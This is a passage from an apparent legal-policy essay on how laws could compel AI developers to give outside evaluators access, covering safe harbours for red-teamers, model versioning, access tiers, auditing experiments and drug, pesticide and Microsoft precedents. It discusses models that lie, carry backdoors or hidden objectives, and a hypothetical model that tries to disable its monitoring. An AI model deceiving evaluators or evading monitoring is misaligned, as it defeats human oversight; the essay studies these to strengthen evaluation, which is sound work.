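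Article 2(3) of the regulation rules out any obligation on the owner to disclose trade secrets, and recital 13, part of the explanatory preamble, extends this to undisclosed know-how. ECTA (2026), an association of European intellectual property practitioners, calls this a big limitation on what the system can achieve. The licensee must therefore supply the missing knowledge itself. Under Article 5(1)(f), the Commission may license only someone with the capacity to exploit the invention swiftly. The Commission can arrange meetings between the owner and the licensee, but the owner does not have to teach the licensee anything.

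European legislators chose this limit after a pandemic in which know-how was a main subject of dispute. The European Commission cited the COVID-19 crisis as a reason for proposing the regulation. In October 2020, India and South Africa asked the World Trade Organization to suspend several kinds of intellectual property protection for COVID-19 products, including protection for undisclosed information. In June 2022, its members agreed to a much narrower decision, which helped developing countries authorise the use of vaccine patents but did not require any company to share know-how.

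Moderna came close to running the experiment that the test describes when it announced in October 2020 that it would not enforce its COVID-19 patents against vaccine makers during the pandemic. The announcement did not lead other manufacturers to start producing its vaccine, because they still lacked its methods, trained staff and supplies. Afrigen, a South African company backed by the World Health Organization, made a laboratory-scale version from public information without Moderna's help in early 2022, more than a year after Moderna's own vaccine came into use.

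Drug companies took the episode as proof that patents were never the real obstacle, while campaigners took it as a reason to compel the sharing of know-how too. Afrigen's work partly supports both sides, since it showed that outsiders could rebuild the missing knowledge, but slowly. Even slow rebuilding would not help an AI evaluator. A rebuilt vaccine can protect people as well as the original, but a rebuilt model would be a different model, so testing it would not show whether the developer's model is safe.

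To close the gap, the legal scholars Olga Gurgula and John Hull argued in 2021 that governments should be able to add trade secrets to compulsory licences for vaccine patents. The most serious objection is that disclosure is hard to reverse. A patent owner regains its exclusive right when the licence ends, but a competitor that has learned a secret manufacturing process will still know it. Companies might also invest less in secret methods, or write less down, if a government could order them to share. Much know-how is the skill of experienced staff, which an order to hand over documents would not transfer. In the United States, trade secrets have constitutional protection, so a compelled transfer might require compensation.

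These objections are weaker for evaluators than for rival manufacturers. An evaluator needs to test the model, not learn how to build it, and can run the tests on the developer's computers without taking a copy. Musser points out that someone who can only send queries to a model may still be able to train a cheaper imitation from its answers, but a law can forbid that use and limit who gets access. The larger problem is that an order to open a secret model, supply staff and keep the system running is an access duty, even if the statute calls it a licence and attaches a fee. The drafter would do better to state the duty explicitly, as the EU did in Article 92 of the AI Act.

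### Safe harbours for testers

A licence is best at giving evaluators immunity from legal claims, which AI researchers have been requesting for years. They based the request on computer security, where outsiders look for flaws in other people's software. In 2022 the US Justice Department announced that it would no longer prosecute good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law, as CyberScoop recounts. The policy covers only criminal charges, so companies can still bring civil suits.

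In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies for two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not take legal action against good-faith research that followed its rules for disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not suspend the researchers' accounts. Either protection is of limited use without the other, as the public API case shows.

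At the time, OpenAI, Google and Meta gave some legal protection to security research, such as work on unauthorised access to accounts, but this generally did not cover research on whether a model behaves safely. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* names Cohere and OpenAI as partial exceptions. It also quotes policies in which Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher was acting in good faith. A researcher with unwelcome findings would have had reason to worry about how the company would use that discretion. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* still found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection.

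Companies can now adopt a standard text that authorises and legally protects people who test AI systems. HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes that reward people for reporting security flaws, published this Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor in January 2026. It builds on a 2022 framework for ordinary software that HackerOne describes as widely adopted. The text protects testers only against companies that adopt it. The agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI made in autumn 2026 go much further, but only for the few evaluators the companies chose.

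*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends safe harbours that protect testers from both lawsuits and account suspensions. A tester would be protected only if it followed disclosed rules, and would have to show that it had done so if a dispute arose. Developers could already make similar promises by contract, including a promise not to retaliate against researchers who report flaws.

A statute could improve on these promises in some respects. It would bind developers that refuse to make them and let a court or regulator decide who had acted in good faith. It could also protect testers against third parties, such as an author whose book a model has memorised. Developers mainly worry that people who want to misuse a model will call themselves researchers. Accreditation would address much of that worry, because the public body would check evaluators before they began.

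Accreditation would also exclude many of the people Longpre and colleagues wanted to protect. A graduate student who finds a way past a chatbot's safeguards is unlikely to belong to an accredited organisation, and may need legal protection more than METR does. Congress could give immunity to anyone who tests a public product under published rules, and require accreditation only for evaluators who need access to something the developer has not released.

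## Defining what must be provided when the model keeps changing

A statute that compels access has to define what the developer must provide. The US licence for cover versions can identify a song by name because the song doesn't change. An AI service may change several times in a month under the same name. If the law identified the model only by name, the developer would in effect decide which version evaluators got on the day of the test.

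### What determines how a model behaves

The weights matter most, and any further training changes them. Developers usually give a heavily retrained model a new name or number, but this is only a custom.

The system prompt and several other parts of the system also affect the answers. Safety filters, which are often smaller AI systems, inspect requests and answers and block some of them. Tools let the model search the web or run code, and the software around the model controls how much of its earlier work the model can access. A reasoning-effort setting determines how long the model works on a problem before answering. A developer can change any of these while keeping the same weights and model name.

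Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three such changes to Claude Code, its programming tool, in March and April 2026. On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to shorten waiting times. On 26 March it introduced a bug that made the model keep discarding its earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour. On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt limiting the length of answers, and one evaluation later showed that this lowered performance by 3%. Anthropic had reversed all three changes by 20 April, and the models kept their names throughout. The changes made Claude Code worse but did not affect the API, so an evaluator testing only through the API would have missed them. Anthropic's own evaluations did not at first reproduce the problems users reported.

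The same weights can also appear under different names. In June 2026 Anthropic released one model as Claude Fable 5 for the general public and as Claude Mythos 5 for selected organisations that defend computer systems. Fable 5 had strong safety filters, some of which Anthropic removed for Mythos 5. When Fable 5's filters flagged a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the service notified the user. Testing Fable 5's hacking skills in the ordinary way would therefore have mostly tested Opus 4.8. For its own hacking tests, Anthropic ran Fable 5 in a mode that blocked such requests instead of passing them to Opus 4.8. It also planned a version for biology researchers with the biology filters off and the hacking filters on.

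Fable 5 then changed but kept its name. Anthropic suspended it on 12 June, after the US government imposed export controls, and brought it back on 1 July. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it returned with a new filter that blocked over 99% of attempts to use a workaround found by researchers at Amazon. The filter also flagged harmless programming requests more often. A licence that named only "Claude Fable 5" would have covered two different services but not Mythos 5, which has the same weights.

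Developers also have versions that no customer sees. They save copies of a model during training (checkpoints), make variants for particular jobs, and often keep a "helpful-only" version without the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. An evaluator should test the public version with the filters on to find out what a malicious customer could do with the service, but it needs the helpful-only version with the filters off to find out what the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards.

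### A test in March and a repeat in April

In a hypothetical case, a licence gives an evaluator access to "Model A" on 1 March. The evaluator asks the model 200 times to write a working attack on a piece of test software, and the model succeeds 30 times, or 15%. On 20 March the developer rewrites the system prompt, tightens a safety filter and lowers the default reasoning effort, but keeps the same weights and name. On 1 April the evaluator repeats the test, and the model succeeds 12 times, or 6%.

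If nothing relevant had changed, a gap that large would arise by chance only about three times in a thousand. So the evaluator can be fairly sure that the service has changed, but it can't tell why the success rate fell. If the filter caused the drop, anyone who gets round the filter will find the model as capable as before. If the lower reasoning effort caused it, a user may be able to turn it up again. If the developer announced that Model A had become safer, the evaluator could neither confirm nor refute the claim.

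If the evaluator had the old parts, it could restore them one at a time until the rate went back up. Anthropic did much the same with Claude Code, removing lines of the system prompt one by one to see what each did. But the developer in this case has complied with the licence, because it is still serving Model A.

### Snapshots, successors and employee access

The most direct solution is to license a snapshot, one exact version that the developer must keep unchanged for a set period. The snapshot must include the system prompt, filters, tools and settings as well as the weights. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators need this kind of stable access, even after newer versions appear, so that others can repeat a test and developers cannot report only the runs that went well.

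Keeping old versions available costs money, so developers should have to do it only for a limited period, perhaps a year. A developer may also have good reason to take a dangerous version offline, as OpenAI did with the main model in the Hugging Face attack. The law could allow that but require the developer to store the version securely and restart it for an authorised test.

A snapshot goes out of date, however. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model can change a lot in the last four weeks before release, so evaluators may test something quite different from what customers get. A right to successors would solve this by extending the licence to whatever replaces the named version, but the drafter would have to define "successor". Names are a poor guide, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 show. Descent is a better test, because a developer can usually tell whether it made a model by altering an earlier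 one. But a model trained from scratch would fail that test even if it replaced the old one in every product, so the clause should also cover any model that the developer offers in place of the licensed one.

Another possibility is to give evaluators access to whatever the developer's employees can use, which the European Commission can already request. This standard would not need updating as models change, and it includes unreleased models. It is also fairly easy to police, since it is a clear breach if staff can use an internal model and the evaluator cannot. But employees do not all have the same access, and they may not use what customers use. Some of Anthropic's staff were using a test version of Claude Code during the problems of spring 2026, and Anthropic has since promised to move more of them to the exact public version. An evaluator with only employee access might test a service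 that no customer has, and still could not repeat an old test.

The law could instead define access by the purpose of the test. Section 5(e) of the FRONTIER Act does this by entitling the evaluator to whatever is "reasonably necessary" for its assessment. METR's list of what an incident investigation needs similarly starts with the questions and derives the access from them. A purpose rule can cover versions and tools that nobody had thought of when the law passed. But it invites a dispute over every request, and the developer has the advantage because it knows what exists, while an evaluator is unlikely to ask for a checkpoint it doesn't know about.

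A drafter would do best to combine these rules. The developer would keep a snapshot of each tested version, give access to its successors, and provide anything else the test reasonably required. It would also give the evaluator a list of current versions and a dated log of changes. In the hypothetical case, the evaluator could then rerun the March test on the March version, run it again on the April version, and read in the log what the developer did on 20 March. Employee access would also help with unreleased models, which a list of named versions can easily leave out.

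### Modified models in the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives bill's definition of a frontier model adds up the computing used in original training and later fine-tuning, so a model can come under the law after its release. For example, if a developer trained a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and later used another 2 × 10²⁵ to improve it, the total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ would exceed the bill's threshold.

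The bill also defines a "substantial modification" as "a significant change in how such model is deployed" that makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. The bill's examples are enabling a new kind of fine-tuning, releasing weights and adding a feature. A developer must publish a report on the model by the time it deploys such a change, and the Commerce Department may order an extra assessment afterwards.

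This definition would be a poor trigger for an evaluator's right of access. It refers to how a developer deploys a model, so it is unclear whether it covers a developer that retrains the weights and offers the result in the same way as before. The bill's definition of a frontier model suggests that it might, because that definition mentions fine-tuning and reinforcement learning alongside "other substantial modification". The trigger is also somewhat circular, because a change counts only if it makes an assessment necessary, and it may take an assessment to find that out. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write criteria, and each developer would describe in its safety framework how it decides whether a change counts.

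The changes to Model A on 20 March would almost certainly not count, since a tighter filter and a lower effort setting hardly call for a new risk assessment. Excluding them is reasonable for a bill concerned with new dangers, but they still spoiled the evaluator's repeat test. A licence therefore needs a log of all changes that could affect results, including ones that seem to make the model safer. Under section 5(i), an evaluator must report within seven days of determining that material changes to a model have invalidated an earlier finding. The bill does not expressly require the developer to tell the evaluator about such changes, so the evaluator would have to keep asking.

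Section 8 of the bill has the most useful wording for a successor clause. It lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An order under this section also applies to any model made by modifying the named model's weights, unless the order provides otherwise, so a developer could not escape it by retraining the model slightly and renaming it. The modifications listed in the bill are fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, quantization (storing the weights less precisely to save memory), pruning (removing some of them) and merging with another model. The order also covers any later model trained "in substantial part" on the named model's outputs, weights or internal representations.

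A licence could adopt the rule on modified models almost word for word, but the rule on later models needs a limit on whom it binds. Emergency orders bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them. Without a similar limit, an evaluator licensed to test one company's model might claim access to a rival's model trained on the first model's outputs. Neither rule would cover a replacement trained from scratch on new data. Nor would either rule preserve an old system prompt or filter, because changing those doesn't produce a new model.

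### Three levels of access

Once the law has identified the right version, it must specify how much access the evaluator gets to it. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, AL1 to AL3, which combine access to the model with information about it and time to test it. Each level includes everything in the level below.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Queries, chains of thought, checkpoints, helpful-only versions, filters that the evaluator can switch off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, probabilities of possible next words, control over how the model picks words, the filters' responses | All internal values, fine-tuning towards any goal the evaluator specifies, direct access to the filters |
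| Information | System prompt, tools and permissions, outline of training topics, the developer's statements about its own tests, description and performance of safeguards | Detailed test methods, non-public tool configurations and settings | Breakdown of training data, full internal test reports and transcripts, filter thresholds, rules on staff access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
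| Suitable for | Minor updates or low-risk models | Large gains in capability | Step changes in capability, or release decisions that depend on the results |

AL1 is "black-box" access, but it gives evaluators much more than customers get, including the ability to switch off the filters and query a helpful-only version of the model. A statute that promised only "API access" would therefore fall short even of AL1. AL2 adds ordinary fine-tuning, and Charnock and colleagues consider this level clearly feasible for developers today. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

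They match the levels to three standards in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which requires signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. On their reading, AL1 is the minimum. They based the levels on published research, expert discussions, public information about companies' practices and the wording of the code. They did not measure experimentally how much each level improves a test, so a developer could fairly ask for evidence before accepting AL3.

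### How much deeper access improves a test

Goyal and colleagues provide some of that evidence. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much of the audited model each network could access, how many queries it was allowed, and how large it was, using size as their measure of computing power. They ran each combination 64 times with different random choices and compared the scores to see when one resource made up for a lack of another.

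| | Fairness | Manipulated answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question for the auditor | How much do average predictions differ between two groups? | Did the developer return the model's answer to some other input? | Is the model's reply a lie? |
| Models | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B, Qwen 72B |
| Access, least to most | Prediction, raw score, three hidden layers | Prediction, raw score, three hidden layers | Reply text, word probabilities, hidden layers at six depths |
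| Number of queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | From a single query up to 1,400 for each classifier | Between 100 and 3,000 transcripts for each language model |
| Auditor's size, in adjustable numbers | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

The classifiers are tiny models that sort made-up data into two classes. The other four are open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. Hidden layers are the stages of calculation between a model's input and its output.

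In the fairness test, deeper access made little difference. For auditors above the smallest sizes, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. A larger auditor cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, and deeper access by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is as expected, because a fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so anyone with enough outputs can estimate it.

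Goyal and colleagues scored the other two tasks by how reliably the auditor ranked a dishonest answer above an honest one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For manipulated answers, an auditor that saw only the model's predictions scored about 0.5, regardless of its size or how many queries it made. The developer had chosen a plausible false answer, and the answer alone did not reveal which input it came from. On average, access to the raw score added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output 0.06, and the layer nearest the input 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. With all of this access, the average score was still only about 0.7. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, mostly once the auditor could see inside the model.

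This result matters for a law that offers evaluators only an API account, because they would have to trust that the answers come from the model they asked to test, running normally. The concern is realistic, since *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic briefly weakened some of Fable 5's answers without telling users. A developer could also fake the internal values, but Goyal and colleagues consider this harder because the values at many layers would have to be consistent with one another.

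The lie detection results are the most useful for negotiating access because they show roughly how many extra queries can make up for a lack of internal access. The auditor scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer. An evaluator without internal access could therefore come close to matching one with a single layer by making thirty times as many queries. The hidden layer nearest the output added 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Making the auditor 25 times larger added at most 0.035. If these figures held for frontier models, an evaluator looking for lies might need only one layer and many queries, and the developer could keep the other layers private.

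But the rate varied between models. With only the reply text, the auditor scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral. Full access added 0.08 for Gemma and 0.21 for Mistral. Mistral was also the only model for which more transcripts could fully make up for missing hidden layers. A fixed legal minimum could therefore be more than enough for one developer's model and too little for another's.

The high scores also depended on the kind of lie. The auditors had trained on models told to lie about simple true-or-false statements. Goyal and colleagues then tested them on models that denied knowing an answer when a user stated a harmful purpose, changed their usual answer under similar pressure, or misdescribed themselves. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. More training transcripts often lowered scores on these other lies slightly, perhaps because the auditors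 had learned the details of one kind of lie too well. On the changed answers, the auditors did no better than guessing (0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral), and seeing hidden layers made their scores slightly worse. Real evaluators will usually be looking for lies that nobody has labelled for them, so 0.67 is probably a better guide than 0.98 to how this method would perform in practice.

These experiments are limited evidence for legislation. The small classifiers take five numbers as input and have three hidden layers, so they resemble a frontier model only loosely. The language models are open models well behind the frontier, and Goyal and colleagues tested them on one task with benchmark data. A better auditing method might also let auditors learn more from the same access.

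None of the three tasks measures dangerous capabilities or lets the auditor retrain the model, though retraining is one of the main reasons to want AL2. Charnock and colleagues think that different kinds of access mostly can't substitute for one another. They give the example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, which an evaluator could miss even after millions of queries. Goyal and colleagues cite an earlier exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team with only API access did not.

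More queries are therefore a good substitute when the evaluator is measuring something visible in the model's ordinary outputs, such as how often it refuses a type of request. They are a poor one when the developer might be returning false answers, when the behaviour depends on a rare trigger, or when the evaluator needs to know what the model could do after retraining. Goyal and colleagues recommend that rules specify access, data and computing power together for each kind of audit. A statute could let a regulator set these combinations and revise them as better experiments appear.

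### Time, computing power, documents and staff

A week of access is of limited use, even if it is white-box access to the right snapshot. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests, adapt old ones or rerun tests that failed. Their figure of 20 business days comes from the EU code, which treats that as enough for most evaluations. Incident investigations may need longer. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full inquiry into an incident's causes to take weeks or months. A statute should start the access period when the evaluator's access works, since a developer could otherwise use up the period on account set-up and security checks.

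The law also needs to set a minimum number of queries that evaluators can run. Suppose a model tries to disable its monitoring once in every 1,000 runs. An evaluator limited to 300 runs has about a 26% chance of seeing this at least once. With 3,000 runs, the chance rises to 95%. Usage limits that suit ordinary customers can therefore prevent evaluators from seeing rare behaviour, even if the developer does not intend this. Evaluators also need enough computing power to analyse the results. For white-box work, that computing power must be on the developer's machines if the weights are to stay there.

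Documents can save much of this effort. If the developer shares its own test reports, the evaluator can skip what is already well established and look for gaps. Agreements between METR and Anthropic indicate what is practical. In METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines part of an Anthropic risk report from February 2026, the evidence included five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. For a 2025 review, METR also interviewed key employees.

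Staff help is the hardest of these to put into a statute. Engineers may be the only people who know why a filter behaves oddly or which checkpoint preceded a change in training, and they are usually busy with the next release. Charnock and colleagues suggest that each developer appoint one person to coordinate evaluations, as companies do for outside assessments in other industries. The law could require a named contact, set a deadline for answering written questions and cap the hours of interviews. Anthropic has already gone further for the US government, promising in *Redeploying Fable 5* to assign technical staff to work alongside government testers before major releases and to give the testers a significant amount of computing power. A developer that has made such a promise would struggle to argue that helping an accredited evaluator is impractical, though it could reasonably object to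 helping ten at once.

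## Learning from laws that force a firm to hand something over for a price

Three precedents are more useful for working out how to enforce an access duty than patent and song licences, which help little because their licensees already had what they needed from the owner. The CREATES Act makes US drug companies sell samples of their medicines to firms that want to copy them. The US pesticide law lets a company rely on safety studies that another company paid for. In 2004 the European Commission ordered Microsoft to give its rivals technical information about Windows and to keep that information current. In each case the firm lost the right to refuse but could still ask for money.

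### Drug samples under the CREATES Act

The maker of a generic drug, a cheaper copy of a brand-name medicine, must show regulators that the copy acts in the body as the original does, so it needs samples of the original for testing. Most generic makers buy these from a wholesaler, but some brand-name companies controlled distribution so tightly that no wholesaler could sell to them. According to the findings in a 2019 House bill, published by the House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats, some companies justified this by citing federal safety programmes. These programmes restrict who may handle especially dangerous drugs, such as thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects. Generic makers could sue under antitrust law, but this was slow. Mylan sued Celgene in 2014 over samples of thalidomide and a related cancer drug, and the companies did not settle until 2019.

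Congress passed the CREATES Act in December of that year. The text on GovInfo, the US government's publications site, lets anyone developing a generic request "sufficient quantities" of the original drug, and the generic maker decides how much its tests require. It must send the request by certified or registered mail to a named officer of the brand-name company, and give a contact person and a delivery address. If the company has not delivered within 31 days of receiving the letter, the generic maker can sue. If the generic maker wins, the court must order delivery without delay, and may do so before working out what the company owes.

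Under the Act, the company may charge no more than the drug's latest wholesale acquisition cost, roughly its list price to wholesalers. It may not discriminate against generic makers or attach further conditions to the sale. Because the company has already set a price for everyone else, nobody has to argue about what a sample is worth to a firm that may go on to take most of the drug's sales.

The company can defend itself by showing that it no longer made or sold the drug and had none in stock, or that the generic maker could buy enough from wholesalers. It also has a defence if it made a proper offer within 14 days (20 for drugs under a safety programme) and the generic maker did not accept. But if it delayed without a legitimate business reason, or disobeyed the court's order, the court must award enough money to deter it, up to all the revenue the drug earned during the delay. For a drug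 with sales of $1 billion a year, a six-month delay could cost the company about $500 million, far more than the samples are worth.

The Act deals with the safety excuse by letting the health secretary decide instead of the seller. For a drug with restricted distribution, the generic maker applies to the secretary, who has 120 days to authorise the purchase. If the tests don't involve human trials, the generic maker need only agree to any conditions the secretary thinks necessary. If they do, it must show that participants will be protected to a standard comparable to the safety programme's. The authorisation states that supplying the drug will not breach the programme, and the brand-name company is not liable if the generic maker handles the drug carelessly.

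AI developers would probably refuse some requests on security grounds, sometimes rightly. A drafter could adopt the CREATES solution almost unchanged. The public body that accredits evaluators would decide whether an evaluator's security was good enough, and the developer would not be liable to others for an evaluator's leaks. A leak would still harm the developer, and an evaluator with little money could not pay compensation, so the security standard would have to be high.

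The timetable would be harder to transfer. A generic maker that wants a restricted drug may wait about five months (120 days for authorisation and another 31 for delivery) before it can win a case. An AI service may well change in that time, although the drug will not. A law for evaluators would have to move the security check ahead of any request, by accrediting each evaluator once, and then give the developer only days to respond to each request.

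Evidence on how well the Act works is thin. Generic makers seem to have brought few suits under it. This may be because companies now send the samples without being sued, or because generic makers still find suing unattractive. The Congressional Budget Office expected proposals of this kind to save the government several billion dollars over ten years, but that was a forecast.

A model also differs from a drug sample in ways that matter for the law. The generic maker uses up its samples in testing, and the seller's duty ends on delivery. If a developer handed over a copy of the model's weights, the evaluator could keep using them indefinitely, and a thief could copy them. If the evaluator instead tested the model on the developer's computers, the developer's duty would last as long as the tests, and a judge could not enforce it with a single order to deliver. A developer could also give evaluators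 a different version from the one its customers use, whereas a drug company can't easily send a weakened sample because regulators have approved the drug's composition.

The Act covers only approved drugs, so a close copy of it for AI would cover only released models. Its penalty would not work on internal models either, because the cap is tied to the product's revenue and would be zero for a model with no customers.

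A 2022 Senate bill on GovInfo comes closer to an evaluator's purpose, because it proposed that a government official order companies to supply product samples for "qualified research", not only for a rival's application. The applicant would have to request an amount reasonable for the research, and the order would specify the quantity. An official could do the same for a model by setting the number of queries and the length of access, so the developer would not have to accept the evaluator's own estimate.

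### Pesticide data and payment after use

Before a company can sell a pesticide in the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must register it based on safety studies, which can cost millions of dollars. The Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA) lets a second company that wants to sell the same chemical rely on the first company's studies instead of repeating them, which saves money and laboratory animals.

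Under the text of FIFRA on GovInfo, for 15 years after a company submits a study, the EPA may use it to support another company's application without the first company's permission. The applicant must have offered to pay the first company and must prove that it delivered the offer. If the companies have not agreed on an amount, or on a way of reaching one, within 90 days, either can demand binding arbitration. FIFRA forbids the EPA to delay a registration while the companies are settling the payment. But for ten years after a new active ingredient is registered, nobody else may rely on the first company's studies of it.

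The arbitrators come from the roster of the American Arbitration Association, a private body whose rules and fees apply, according to FindLaw's *Arbitration of pesticide data disputes*. A company that wants an arbitrator must describe the dispute, state the sum or other remedy it seeks and show that the waiting period has passed, as CustomsMobile's *Arbitration of pesticide data disputes* sets out. A data owner that refuses to take part loses its right to payment, and an applicant that refuses, or fails to pay the award, loses its registration. Courts can overturn an award only for fraud, misrepresentation or other misconduct.

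A 1972 law left the EPA to decide the compensation when companies disagreed, although the agency had little expertise in valuing data. Lawsuits over that law badly slowed registration, so in 1978 Congress gave the job to arbitrators. Data owners kept resisting in court. The Supreme Court ruled on their property claims in Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984) and upheld compulsory arbitration in Thomas v. Union Carbide (1985).

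FIFRA does not specify how arbitrators should calculate the payment. A Columbia University law-review article from soon after the Union Carbide decision describes an industry divided over what standard they should use, if any. Data owners wanted a share of what the studies were worth to the newcomer, which could reach the market years earlier by using them. Newcomers wanted to pay a share of what the studies had cost. If the studies cost $4 million and the newcomer stood to make $20 million by avoiding the delay, half the cost would be $2 million, while a quarter of the benefit would be $5 million. In an early case, the arbitrators combined the two approaches and ordered PPG Industries to pay Stauffer Chemical half the direct cost of Stauffer's tests and a royalty on PPG's own sales.

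The most useful feature of FIFRA for a drafter is that an applicant who offers to pay gets the benefit before the amount is settled, so the owner gains nothing by dragging out the negotiation. Under a similar rule, a developer that wanted a large fee for computing power or staff time could claim it later without delaying the tests.

But paying later is harder for a nonprofit evaluator than for a pesticide company, which can set aside part of its sales revenue for the eventual award. The evaluator has no such revenue and might have to turn down an investigation that could end in a bill it couldn't pay. A developer with a right to payment might have billed the Hugging Face investigators for the computing that OpenAI gave them free. The law would therefore need to cap the payment at an amount the evaluator knows before it begins.

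FIFRA can work in this order because the EPA already has the studies on file and the data owner doesn't have to do anything. The EPA consults the studies on the newcomer's behalf, so the newcomer doesn't even need to see them. Governments do not keep copies of frontier models, so a developer that disliked the terms could still delay a test by being slow to open an account for the evaluator.

The comparison works better for documents. Under section 5 of the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would receive each evaluator's report. Congress could let other accredited evaluators use those reports, and any developer test results submitted with them, without asking the developer first, and any payment could be made later.

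When the EPA demands new data on a chemical that several firms sell, the firms can commission one study and split the cost, and FIFRA's arbitrators also settle disputes over these joint studies. Evaluators could likewise share an expensive test, with one team running it and the others using the results. This would partly answer a developer's objection to helping ten evaluators at once, but the shared test would have no independent check.

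### Microsoft's late documentation

In the early 2000s many offices used a central computer, called a work group server, to share files and printers and to manage staff accounts. Companies such as Sun and Novell sold server software that competed with Microsoft's but had to communicate with Windows PCs. Microsoft kept some of the rules for this communication, called protocols, secret. In March 2004 the European Commission found that Microsoft had been abusing its dominant position by refusing to disclose them since October 1998. It fined the company €497 million and gave it 120 days to provide complete and accurate specifications on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

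According to the European Commission's decision of February 2008, the order required Microsoft to keep the specifications up to date and defined its server software to include security patches, upgrades and successors. This worked like a right to successor AI models, since Microsoft could not avoid the order by renaming a new version. Rivals would learn how Microsoft's servers communicated with PCs and then write their own software, but the order did not give them the Windows source code.

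| Date | Documentation and price | Penalties and rulings |
|---|---|---|
| March 2004 | Commission orders disclosure within 120 days | Fine of €497 million |
| December 2004 | | Court refuses to suspend the order |
| October 2005 | Microsoft lowers its royalties; Commission appoints a monitoring trustee | |
| November 2005 | | Commission threatens €2 million a day from 15 December |
| July 2006 | Commission finds that the documentation was still incomplete on 20 June | Penalty of €280.5 million; threat rises to €3 million a day |
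| August 2006 | Microsoft cuts its main royalties by at least 30% | |
| November 2006 | Documentation becomes complete enough to use | |
| May 2007 | 0.5% of a licensee's net revenue, without patents | |
| September 2007 | | Court upholds the order but strikes down most of the trustee's powers |
| October 2007 | A single payment of €10,000, without patents | Commission accepts the price |
| February 2008 | | Penalty of €899 million for the earlier prices |
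| June 2012 | | Court reduces that penalty to €860 million |

According to the EU General Court's judgment on Microsoft's appeal, *Arrêt du Tribunal* (2012), a software company could not have based a product on the documentation until 23 November 2006. That was about 28 months after the original deadline. Out-Law reports that, according to the Commission, Microsoft committed to several new deadlines in between and missed them.

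Microsoft and the Commission disagreed about whose fault this was. Microsoft blamed unclear instructions in its *Statement on July 12 Fine Announced by European Commission* (2006). It said it had received a clear definition of the requirements only that April and had more than 300 employees working on the last batch of documents. The competition commissioner, Neelie Kroes, answered in *Speech Neelie Kroes op persconferentie over op te leggen boetes aan Microsoft* that Microsoft "did not even come close" to providing complete and accurate specifications. The Commission insisted in its announcement, which appears in ECER's *Commissie legt Microsoft een boete van 280 mln euro op* (2006), that the requirements had been specific all along. Microsoft appealed against the July 2006 penalty but withdrew the appeal in October 2007, so no court ruled on who was right.

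Microsoft had also offered rivals its source code, but a rival would have had to work out the protocols from an enormous amount of code and might later have faced accusations of copying it. AI developers might make a similar offer, and an evaluator given thousands of internal files could still be unable to run a test. The Commission asked for "usable documentation", and a statute for evaluators should also define success by what the recipient can do with the material.

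The Commission had help judging the documents. In the autumn of 2005 Sun, Oracle, Novell and IBM signed agreements to inspect them for three days each, and the Commission asked each company whether the specifications were complete and the royalties fair. It also hired outside technical experts. Checking was still slow, and EUbusiness (2007) reported that in March 2007 the trustee was still testing the version Microsoft had submitted the previous November.

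### Thirteen versions of a price

While the documentation was late, Microsoft and the Commission also argued about what a "reasonable" price was. In May 2005 they agreed that Microsoft could charge for its own innovations but not for "strategic value", meaning the value that the protocols had only because most offices used Windows. For example, a protocol that any competent engineer could have designed is worth very little as technology, but a server company might pay millions for it because its product would not work with customers' PCs otherwise.

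The principles did not determine a specific price. The EU General Court counted thirteen successive versions of Microsoft's licence agreements between May 2005 and May 2007. In March 2007 Microsoft asked the Commission to name the rates it would accept. The Commission declined because it saw its job as checking Microsoft's rates, not choosing them. Under Microsoft's offer that May, a company with €20 million in yearly sales of its server product would have paid €100,000 a year. Five months later, the price was a one-time fee of €10,000.

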